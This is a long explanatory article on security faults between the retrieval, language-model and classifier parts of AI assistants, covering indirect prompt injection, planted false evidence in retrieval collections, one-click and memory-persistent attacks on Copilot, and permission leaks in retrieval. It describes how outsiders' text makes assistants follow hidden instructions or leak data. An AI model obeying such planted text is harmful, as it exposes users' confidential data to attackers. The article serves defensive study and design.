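# Security risks created by combining retrieval, dialogue and classifier components in AI systems

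## The components, their junctions and what counts as a fault between them

Many AI products combine several models and ordinary programs, and researchers call them compound AI systems. A common design has a search component that fetches documents, a large language model that writes answers, and classifiers that block unsafe or hostile text. The parts often come from different organisations. A component builder makes a model or a search engine, and an integrator assembles the parts into a product. The product's security depends partly on its junctions, the points where one component's output becomes another's input. A product can leak data or follow an outsider's instructions even when every part works as its builder intended.

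In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on compound systems, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) divide the usual pipeline into query pre-processing, retrieval, generation and post-processing. They complain that most research examines one layer at a time, and cite earlier work in which models designed to protect privacy leaked data once they ran alongside other software.

### One request through a staff assistant

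A company might give its employees an assistant that answers questions about their mail and documents. The assistant has a chat window, an input classifier, a retriever (the search component), a dialogue model (the language model that writes the answer) and an output classifier. Another program, the orchestrator, connects them. An employee in purchasing asks when the Norden contract comes up for renewal.

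The orchestrator sends the question to the input classifier, which allows it, and then to the retriever, which returns five passages. Two come from the signed contract, two from colleagues' emails, and one from an email from Norden's sales office. The dialogue model writes an answer from these passages, the output classifier allows it, and the chat window displays it.

| Component | Receives | Returns | What its output leaves open |
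|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Typed text; later, the approved answer | A request with the employee's identity; later, text on the screen | Whether the employee wrote the text or pasted it from elsewhere |
| Input classifier | The typed message | "Allowed" or "not allowed" | Whether anything else that enters the prompt is harmless |
| Retriever | The question and the employee's identity | Five passages, ranked by closeness to the question | Whether the passages are true, and whether their authors deserve trust |
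| Dialogue model | One text holding instructions, passages and question | An answer, or a request for another search | Which part of the text produced the answer |
| Output classifier | The answer | "Allowed" or "not allowed" | Whether the answer is correct |

The retriever works on embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same to the question, and the retriever ranks passages by the angle between the two:

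similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Suppose each text is represented by two numbers instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. The question is (0.8, 0.6), the renewal mail is (0.6, 0.8) and the canteen menu is (−0.6, 0.8). The mail scores 0.96 and the menu 0, so the system uses the mail in its answer. The score does not depend on who wrote a passage. Microsoft advertises that the index behind its Copilot assistant can quickly search billions of vectors.

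The orchestrator then builds the prompt. It joins the company's standing instructions, the five passages and the question into one stream of text, which the dialogue model continues one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Answering from fetched documents in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The orchestrator can put headings or tags around the passages, but these are more text in the same stream. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C stresses that current language models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

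A classifier, which vendors often call a guardrail, scores a text, say from 0 to 1, and compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, texts that score 0.79 and 0.02 are both labelled "allowed". A lower threshold blocks more hostile text but also more harmless questions. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of guardrail models as a binary safe or unsafe verdict. In such a design, the next component receives the label but not the score.

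The orchestrator handles everything between these models. Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* describes an orchestrator that processes the prompt, determines what further information the request needs, fetches it and works with the language model to produce a response. An orchestrator also determines what happens when a component fails. For example, if the output classifier does not reply within two seconds, the orchestrator can pass the answer on unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed), and neither classifier's builder decides which.

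Microsoft describes a similar path for 365 Copilot. Copilot takes a prompt from an application such as Word, adds material that the user already has permission to read, sends the result to the language model and post-processes the response. During post-processing, it runs safety and privacy checks, searches company data again and generates commands. Copilot therefore has more junctions than the staff assistant, and some of them bring in new text after the model has answered.

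### Interface contracts, and how they fail to meet

Each component has an interface contract, written or not, consisting of what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's version of this idea, in which a specification covers two sets of behaviour. The first contains everything the system ought to do, and the second contains every case in which the system's surroundings break its input restrictions. A component that receives forbidden input therefore meets its specification whatever it does next.

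A(X) denotes what component X assumes about its input, and G(X) denotes what it guarantees about its output. A junction from component X to component Y is sound if G(X) implies A(Y), meaning that Y can handle every output X may produce. A security property is a statement about the whole system that must hold even when someone tries to break it, for example that nobody outside the company can read an employee's mail. Exfiltration, which is moving confidential data to a place an outsider can read, breaks that property. A junction has a fault when every component meets its own specification but the system still breaks a security property because G(X) does not imply A(Y).

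The staff assistant has such a fault. Suppose its input classifier never errs. This guarantees only that the message the employee typed contains no hostile instructions. The integrator gave the dialogue model access to the mailbox on the assumption that the whole prompt contains none. But five passages were added to the prompt after the check, and Norden wrote one of them. If that passage contains instructions and the model follows them (indirect prompt injection), no component has failed. The classifier judged the message correctly, the retriever found a relevant mail, and the model followed instructions in its prompt, as its builder trained it to do.

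If an employee instead types a hostile message and the classifier scores it 0.4 when its specification requires 0.9, the fault is inside a component. To tell the two cases apart, we can imagine replacing the suspect component with a perfect one that has the same specification. This would prevent the second breach but not the first.

A fair objection to this definition is that where a fault lies depends on the wording of the specifications. If the classifier's vendor had promised to screen everything that reaches the model, the first case would be a component failure. This is true, and it is one reason to write specifications down, since they determine whether the builder or the integrator has something to repair. For many AI components, no written specification settles the question.

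A guarantee can also cover a narrower subject than the integrator assumes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking AI-made changes to cloud infrastructure, gives the example of a guardrail trained to detect harmful conversation.

Such a guardrail may well allow a normal-looking change to access rights that lets one person both request and approve a payment.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, apply contracts to AI agents, meaning language models that take actions through other software. They add two lists to the assumption and the guarantee: the fields that a component must preserve and the changes it may make. In their smallest example, a policy gateway approves a transfer of 5,000 to a merchant's alias. An adapter, the code that translates the request for the bank, must replace the alias with an account number, and it puts in an attacker's account. The adapter's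 signature is genuine, the operation is still a permitted transfer, and a permit issued after the adapter has run matches the attacker's transfer exactly. The adapter is at fault, so this is not a pure junction fault, but the later checks all work as intended and none of them compares the account with the alias that the gateway approved.

Zheng and Yang sort such failures into four forms, and each has a counterpart in the staff assistant:

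- Truncation drops a fact that a later decision needs. The orchestrator pastes in the body of Norden's mail without the sender, and so discards its provenance, the record of where a text came from and who could have written it.
- Amplification adds authority that the input did not carry. The assistant summarises the mail, and the company files the summary as an internal document. The text has crossed a trust boundary, a line between less and more trusted sources, without anyone vouching for it.
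- Rebinding uses an approval for something other than what it covered, as when the orchestrator edits an answer after the output classifier has allowed it.
- Staleness uses an approval that has expired, such as a stored "allowed" label from before a change of policy.

In 2,560 simulated attacks, the strongest of Zheng and Yang's incomplete designs let a harmful action through 65.6% of the time, and their full design let none through. Zheng and Yang run a security company and wrote both the attacks and the defence. They present the figures as results of conformance tests, and the figures do not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice.

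*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, found mainly long-known defects such as injection and faulty authentication. It also found that a system's architecture affects how far a defect spreads across components. Advisories are a poor way to count junction faults, though, because they record the defect in the code and often omit the path through the model that makes it exploitable.

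### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the best-known account of a program that goes wrong without a bug in the usual sense. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, the compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. Staff later gave the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

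Hardy argues that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse all files in other directories, because users have good reason to name them. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files, present and future, unprotected. He argues that the code was correct until somebody added the licence. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

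Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the debugging file, but could not hand over one for the billing file without having it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control differ fundamentally, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

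The staff assistant resembles Hardy's compiler after it was given its licence. It can read the employee's mail, and it also takes in text from people who cannot read it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks the comparison is, if anything, too hopeful, because a classical confused deputy can be fixed. A compiler can attach a separate permission to each file it opens, but a dialogue model draws on its whole prompt at once, and no one has a dependable way to attach a separate permission to each sentence.

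### Secure parts, insecure whole

Hardy's story is an anecdote, but at about the same time, researchers working on military computer systems proved that some security properties can hold for each part of a system and fail for the whole. McCullough raised the problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and returned to it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). The motive was practical. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains, separate teams build the components of a large system, and everyone would like to verify each component alone and conclude that the whole is secure.

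These proofs divide events into high (secret) and low (public). The original form of noninterference requires that deleting all the high inputs leave the low outputs unchanged. That works only for deterministic systems, so the theorists also used a looser property, deducibility security, which requires whatever a low user observes to be consistent with every possible sequence of high inputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives a small counterexample.

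System A receives secret messages and sends its own at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop", then "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. An observer who sees only these announcements learns nothing about the secret inputs, because one extra outgoing message could always have changed the parity. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of announcing it. Each system is secure on its own. The two are then connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A sends its "stop" to B. Both systems count every message between them, so their counts can differ only because of messages from outside. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", the observer knows that at least one secret message has come in from outside.

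The example fits the language of contracts quite well. A's unpredictable outgoing messages hid its inputs only as long as no public observer could get a second count of those messages. Nobody had written that assumption down, and B's correct behaviour violated it.

McLean studied how the way systems are joined affects their security. In a cascade, the first system feeds the second; with feedback, the second also feeds the first. Several properties that hold in a cascade do not generally hold under feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. McLean also showed that feedback can create a leak that neither system has alone. He joined two systems that each pass zero information from high to low and calculated that the result leaked about 0.17 bits per symbol. The staff assistant also has feedback, because earlier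 answers return to the prompt as conversation history and the dialogue model can call the retriever again.

Some properties do compose. Restrictiveness, McCullough's replacement, requires in effect that a secret input not change any part of the system's state that affects later public behaviour. McLean's separability is simpler and still holds when components are connected in a feedback loop, but it suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones. An assistant that uses outsiders' mail to answer confidential questions can hardly meet that condition. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extended assume-and-guarantee contracts to properties such as noninterference, so that a designer can derive a system's contract from those of its components.

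All of this requires exact specifications, which no one has for a dialogue model, so the theorems cannot be used to certify a staff assistant. They do show that integrators cannot assume a system is secure just because someone has checked each of its parts.

### Where an attacker can stand

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker by what they can reach, including insiders who run the system. Three attacker positions matter most for faults at junctions.

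An attacker who is a user types into the chat window and reads the answers. The input classifier checks everything this attacker writes, and the company knows which account it came from.

An attacker who is an author of content never uses the assistant, but writes an email, a shared document or a web page and waits for the retriever to return it in answer to someone else's question. Classifications of attackers can understate how easy this is. *Cascade*, by Banerjee and colleagues, lets its weakest attacker add files to the document store only where they cannot affect other customers, and lists indirect prompt injection under a privileged attacker with administrative access to the database. That may suit a curated store of manuals, but in a mail assistant, anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into that employee's index.

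A supplier of a model, software package or add-on can tamper with it before the integrator receives it, and checking each delivery separately may not reveal the problem. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) demonstrates this with adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves. Each adapter was harmless alone, but merging them broadly suppressed the model's refusals of harmful requests. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a repository of 1,000 adapters contains 499,500 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

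## How outside text reaches the dialogue model as an instruction

The staff assistant's retriever returns passages close in subject to the employee's question. The dialogue model's builder trained it to use the text in its prompt as material for its answer. Neither component is required to check who wrote that text. Mail from Norden's sales office therefore enters the same prompt as the company's standing instructions, even though the sales office has no authority over the assistant.

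People usually want outside text to influence the dialogue model's answers. An assistant that ignored Norden's mail could not tell the employee what Norden had offered. But a hostile passage can contain instructions or false statements, and a defence against planted instructions may not stop the false statements.

### How the prompt loses its authors

Before it builds the prompt, the orchestrator has good information about who wrote what. The standing instructions come from the company's own settings, the question comes from a logged-in session, and each email has a sender. The orchestrator then joins the texts into one string:

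prompt = s + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + q

Here s denotes the standing instructions, p₁ to p₅ are the passages, q is the question, and "+" means placing one text after another. Different sets of authors can produce the same prompt. Suppose the orchestrator puts the heading "Company policy" above passages from the legal department. If Norden's mail contains that heading with a sentence below it, the prompt may be identical to one in which the legal department wrote the sentence, and nobody could tell from the prompt alone who wrote it.

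Builders of chat models partly fix this problem by reserving special tokens to mark the standing instructions, the user's message and fetched material. A well-built orchestrator prevents ordinary text from producing those tokens, which makes the labels hard for an outsider to forge. But the labels are coarse, so the signed contract and Norden's sales mail are both marked as "fetched material". The model has also learned how to treat each label only from examples, and no rule in the software enforces that treatment.

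### Planted instructions

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. He uses it for applications whose developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then trust the response as if a robust boundary separated the two. In the early cases, the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks in which someone other than the user writes the hostile text and waits for the application to fetch it, which they named indirect prompt injection.

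Greshake and colleagues tested planted instructions on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when the user could not see them. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. They described attackers publishing the text where a search would find it, emailing it to someone whose assistant reads mail, or tricking a user into pasting it. A short planted instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers' demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. They also noticed that some systems filtered typed messages but not retrieved text, which is the fault in the staff assistant.

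Workplace assistants have since had the same problem. The Hacker News reported that GeminiJack, a vulnerability in Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant, could let hidden instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email expose corporate data.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaking, which makes a model break its safety policy, from prompt injection, which makes a model or application treat an attacker's content as instructions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough to prevent prompt injection, because an injected instruction to forward a message or recommend a supplier may break no safety policy. Such an instruction is wrong only because of who gave it, and the prompt often omits that information.

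### Planted evidence

An outsider can mislead the dialogue model with false information alone, without giving it instructions. If the signed contract puts the renewal in June and Norden's mail puts it in March, the model may answer "March" because the mail is more recent or more explicit. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) distinguishes indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions, from a related attack that plants false evidence. Researchers use the term "corpus poisoning" for planting documents for a retriever to find.

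Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text P must meet to make the system answer question Q with a false answer R:

- Retrieval condition: P is among the k passages that the retriever ranks closest to Q.
- Generation condition: the dialogue model answers R when it receives Q with P as its only passage.

The generation condition is based on the working assumption that a text that succeeds alone will also tend to succeed alongside others, though it might not if the others contradict it.

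Zou and colleagues built each planted text in two parts, one to meet each condition. They assumed an attacker who could not read the document collection or query the dialogue model. In the harder setting, the attacker could not query the retriever either. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public question sets and planted five texts per question. The collection for one set, Natural Questions, held 2,681,468 genuine texts. They also used that collection to test PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, with texts that met only one condition.

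| Kind of planted text | Share of planted texts that reached the prompt | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but carries no false answer | 100% | 3% |
| Supports the false answer, with no effort to rank highly | 48% | 69% |
| Orders the model to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Built for both conditions (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, another dataset, texts written only to support the false answer reached the prompt 99% of the time and succeeded on every question. A false text about the right subject may therefore be retrieved without being tailored to the retriever.

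The 97% figure came from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker planted five, so nearly all the retrieved text was usually planted. The pipeline also didn't divide documents into chunks before indexing, as deployed systems usually do, or use a reranker, as they often do. A reranker is a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates.

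Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG with chunking and reranking added. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. Chunking split the planted text, and the reranker preferred passages that answered the question clearly on their own. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of chunking, because the chunks were at most 512 characters long and the original attack's false statements, at about 30 words, would fit inside one. A version of the attack designed to get past both stages succeeded 92% of the time. Its main form requires the attacker to optimise the text against openly available models similar to the victim's reranker, which takes more skill than writing a misleading email.

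Other researchers kept the simple pipeline but limited what the attacker could plant. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed one planted text per question. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested that attack and four others on eight models, limiting the attacker to one document of up to 100 words. They used 100 questions from each of the same three sets, all of which the system answered correctly when not under attack.

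Newer models were not consistently safer. On Natural Questions, a planted passage that presented the false answer as a recent correction succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-4o, 82% against GPT-5.2 and 76% against GPT-5.5. A planted instruction succeeded 41%, 92% and 54% of the time against the same three models. Zhurekbay and colleagues devised an attack that names the correct answer and gives a reason to dismiss it. It succeeded most often against the small model Mistral-7B (89%), and 44% of the time against GPT-5.5.

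They counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. This would include responses that mention the false answer only to reject it, so the figures may overstate the harm for models that discuss conflicts between sources. When Zou and colleagues checked the same counting method by hand, the attack's success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

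Defences reduced the attacks' success, sometimes greatly. On GPT-5.2, a prompt encouraging scepticism about the passages cut the success rate of the planted instruction from 92% to 16%, and that of the false correction from 82% to 20%. Asking the model to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge cut the rates to 9% and 4%, respectively. With this second method, the false correction still succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-5-mini. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test the defences on GPT-5.5.

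The staff assistant would probably do worse than these results suggest. The test questions concern public facts, such as the number of episodes in a television season, which a large model can often recall, but it cannot recall when the Norden contract comes up for renewal. Another of the tested defences answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote, but in a company's files only one passage may contain the correct answer. The attacker in these experiments also knows the question and the correct answer in advance. Norden could meet that condition, because it knows its own renewal date and can easily guess that a customer will ask about it.

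Measurements on realistic company collections are hard to find. The three experiments whose figures appear above all use the same public question sets. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that a collection's subject matter affects security because it changes how easily a defender can detect planted documents. It also summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, in which combined defences worked better than single ones but left some risk.

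*Prevented is Not Protected* also points out that an overall attack success rate does not show how a defence affects individual answers. An integrator who sees only that this rate fell from 82% to 4% cannot tell how many of the remaining answers are correct. The paper's evaluation method saves four matched answers for each question, so readers can check whether a defence prevented an error, introduced a new one or changed answers that no planted text had touched.

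### Links that fill the chat box, and memories that outlast it

Outside text can reach the dialogue model through the chat window as well as through retrieval. The staff assistant's chat window sends on whatever text is in the box, and the orchestrator treats it as text the employee meant to send. Some chat services let anyone write a web link that opens a conversation with text already in the box.

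In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack of this kind on Microsoft's Copilot. According to The Hacker News, one click on a genuine Microsoft link was enough to place the attacker's instructions in the victim's session. Those instructions made Copilot request further instructions from the attacker's server, so examining only the first message would not have shown what data the attacker wanted. Copilot's safeguard against leaks covered only the initial request, and the attacker kept control after the user closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

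The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the model's inability to tell a user's instructions from those in a request. That explains why Copilot obeyed the later messages from the server, but it does not really explain the first step, in which a link put an outsider's text into the chat window labelled as the user's own. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have had reason to follow that text. The fault lay in passing text from the link to the chat window without checking that the user had seen and chosen it.

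Long-term memory causes a similar loss of provenance. The assistant stores selected facts and preferences, and the orchestrator adds them to later prompts. If the assistant reads a hostile web page and stores an instruction from it, that instruction can reappear weeks later, looking like something the user wanted remembered. In Zheng and Yang's terms, this is amplification, because the text gains authority its author never had. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attacker could make an injection persist by having it copied into memory. The Hacker News later reported that an attack called ZombieAgent planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

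TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a chain of three flaws that Varonis disclosed in August 2026 under the name CoSnitch. One part was a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. Another was a web page that put the attacker's instructions into the user's permanent memory when Copilot summarised it. Varonis said the instructions survived changing passwords, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device. Those measures cut off an intruder's access, which the attacker no longer needed. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack. Microsoft rated the chain 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It learned of the problem in December 2025 and, according to the researchers, addressed it only in mid-August 2026, though how it did so is not public.

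If each memory entry had a source and date attached, the orchestrator could at least exclude anything that came from a web page. This information would also help an investigator, who may find a strange instruction in a user's memory long after the page has disappeared.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database executes it as a command. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database cannot interpret any of the text as a command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare because a decade of leaks led to better defaults.

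He thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has an equivalent fix. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens. He sees marking the data and training the model to prefer instructions as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted much the same in December 2025.

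### Marking untrusted text

Marking is the easier of the two measures to adopt, since an integrator can add it without retraining anything. The orchestrator tags outside text or changes its appearance, and the model has standing instructions to treat the marked parts as information only. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as one of several layers. David C reports that Microsoft's techniques make injection harder and that even simple XML tags can help.

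Neither account quantifies the effect of marking. The nearest recent evidence comes from the sceptical prompt that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, which also relies on wording in the prompt to tell the model how to treat other text. It cut the planted instruction's success rate by 76 percentage points on GPT-5.2 but by only four, from 50% to 46%, on Mistral-7B. If marking behaves similarly, its value depends on whether the model's builder trained it to follow such requests, and an integrator who switches to a cheaper model could lose most of the protection even with the same prompt.

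Marking does preserve some provenance, which later components can use. It cannot show whether the marked text is true.

### Training models to rank instructions

Several builders also train their models to rank instructions by source. The system's instructions usually rank first, followed by the application developer's and then the user's, while text from third parties has no authority to redirect the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer. Resistance to users who tried to override higher-ranking instructions reached 99.99%.

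These are large gains, although the tests use the same family of automated attackers as the training. Test sets also stop being useful quickly. VentureBeat pointed out that the GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, covered only known attacks against connectors, the links to outside services. By September, OpenAI had dropped its connector tests because recent models scored too well on them.

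Results for other models come from their developers and from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs attack tests. The figures below appeared in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in VentureBeat and in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models, Meta makes Muse Spark and OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol.

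| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
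| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Newer Gray Swan test | – | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan test | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

Repetition matters because an outsider can send many emails. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

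1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured figure was 63%, so attempts are not independent, probably because some test cases withstand almost every attempt while others fail early. An attacker who can look for the weak cases will succeed more often than average.

The setting matters at least as much. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but failed 78.6% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, and still failed 57.1% of the time with added safeguards. Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time when attacked once in Gray Swan's test, but 31.5% of the time as a browser agent without safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

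With safeguards, the browser figure fell to 0.5%, so much of the protection in a finished product may come from components around the model. Anthropic published a similar breakdown for its Chrome extension, using an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. The figure without safeguards is the relevant one for an integrator who buys only the model.

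The best result so far is for Opus 5. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is strong evidence that training and safeguards have a substantial effect, but it is not a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also do not choose their scenarios at random. Even a rate of 0.2% would mean about 20 successes for every 10,000 hostile emails that reached a prompt.

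Even a future model that ranked its sources without error would depend on the orchestrator to label them. Reprompt gave a stranger's words the user's rank, and CoSnitch's poisoned memory came back in later sessions without the web page that produced it. The model would also accept false evidence, because an email that gives the wrong renewal date contains no instruction that the model could give a lower rank.

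The ranking rule is also hard to state. If an employee asks the assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's manual, the model has to follow third-party text, but only the steps that serve the request. A database doesn't need this exception, because no legitimate user wants the contents of a form field to run as a command. David C therefore advises integrators to put more effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do, for instance by reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, and to avoid language models where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

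## Whose permissions apply when documents are retrieved

Even a passage that is true, harmless and written by a colleague does not belong in an answer if the employee who asked has no right to read it. A company's document store has rules for who may open each file, but the retriever usually searches an index, which is a separate copy of the text. The store's rules do not govern that copy unless the integrator applies them to the index as well.

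*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) explains that vector databases are good at finding the passages most similar to a question but were not designed to determine which passages a particular person may see. The retriever's interface contract guarantees only that its passages are close to the question, but an integrator who shows the resulting answer to an employee assumes that the employee may read every passage used to produce it.

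### Before the search, after it, or not at all

In the simplest arrangement, the retriever runs under one service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and can read the whole index. The orchestrator sends the question and puts the five closest passages in the prompt, without using the employee's identity. This is easy to build, but anyone who can open the chat window can get an answer drawn from any file. The retriever becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, except that the permission at issue is to read files instead of write them.

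Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, simulated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people to measure how often an assistant's long-term memory retrieves forbidden facts. Each fact could go only to those present when someone said it. Retrieval by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of prompts. The histories deliberately included similar facts about other people, so the rate in an ordinary company may be lower. When the search respected each fact's audience, forbidden items no longer took up places in the results, and the share of relevant, permitted facts among the first five rose by 30 percentage points. Checking the finished answer would not reliably reveal the problem, because a model can answer acceptably after reading forbidden items.

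One improvement is to filter the results after the search, which OpenFGA, a software project for checking permissions, calls the most common approach. The retriever fetches its candidates, the orchestrator checks with a permission service whether the employee may view each one, and only the permitted passages go into the prompt. The filter is easy to add to an existing search, and the permission service can use the store's current rules.

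Filtering after retrieval still lets forbidden text leave the database, and a single faulty check is enough to put it in the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore rates this method as insufficient on its own. Other components may also process the text before the filter removes it. In *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), for example, the access filter runs after a reranker has scored the candidates, so the reranker receives forbidden passages that never reach the dialogue model.

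*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a finding by Namboothiri that fetching documents first and filtering them afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The figure probably counts passages that reached the filtering code, since a working filter would keep them out of the prompt. It does not show what share of answers leaked something.

An integrator can instead restrict the search beforehand. The orchestrator looks up what the employee may read, and the database ranks only those passages. There are several ways to do this:

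- Metadata filters store the permitted readers or groups with each passage. They are simple to query, but a change of policy means rewriting many records. If a folder holds 2,000 files of 50 passages each, one change to its readers affects 100,000 passages.
- Separate indexes keep groups of documents physically apart. This gives strong protection to the most sensitive files, but documents with several audiences need several copies. Ten departments can form 1,023 different combinations of readers.
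- Row-level security makes the database itself withhold records that the user may not read, so the orchestrator cannot forget the check.

Some researchers build access policies into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform embeddings differently for each policy, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy.

The survey reports that in a test by Budigi and Sirigiri, row-level security cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. That count alone is weak evidence of an improvement, because zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. A better reason for confidence is that the database applies the same exact rule to every record. The rule still depends on correct labels, and the survey notes that claims of zero leakage almost always assume conditions such as perfectly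 clean permission data.

Restricting the search can also make it less accurate. Large vector databases save time by comparing the question with only some of the stored vectors. Liu cites work by Chronis and colleagues showing that filters violate the assumptions behind this method, so the search may miss passages the employee is allowed to read.

### How a missing source reveals a hidden one

Suppose an employee asks on Monday what she should know before the Norden contract comes up for renewal. On Tuesday, other departments file four papers about dropping Norden, which she isn't allowed to read. She asks the same question on Wednesday. The orchestrator fetches the top five passages and then removes any she lacks permission to see.

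| Passage | Similarity | May she read it? | In Monday's prompt? | In Wednesday's prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper on replacing Norden | 0.94 | No | Not yet filed | No, filtered out |
| Legal advice on ending the contract | 0.92 | No | Not yet filed | No, filtered out |
| Draft notice to Norden | 0.91 | No | Not yet filed | No, filtered out |
| Estimate of the cost of leaving | 0.89 | No | Not yet filed | No, filtered out |
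| Renewal clause of the contract | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norden's mail offering a discount | 0.85 | Yes | Yes | No, ranked sixth |
| Colleague's mail about deliveries | 0.81 | Yes | Yes | No, ranked seventh |
| Colleague's mail about prices | 0.78 | Yes | Yes | No, ranked eighth |
| Price schedule of the contract | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | No, ranked ninth |

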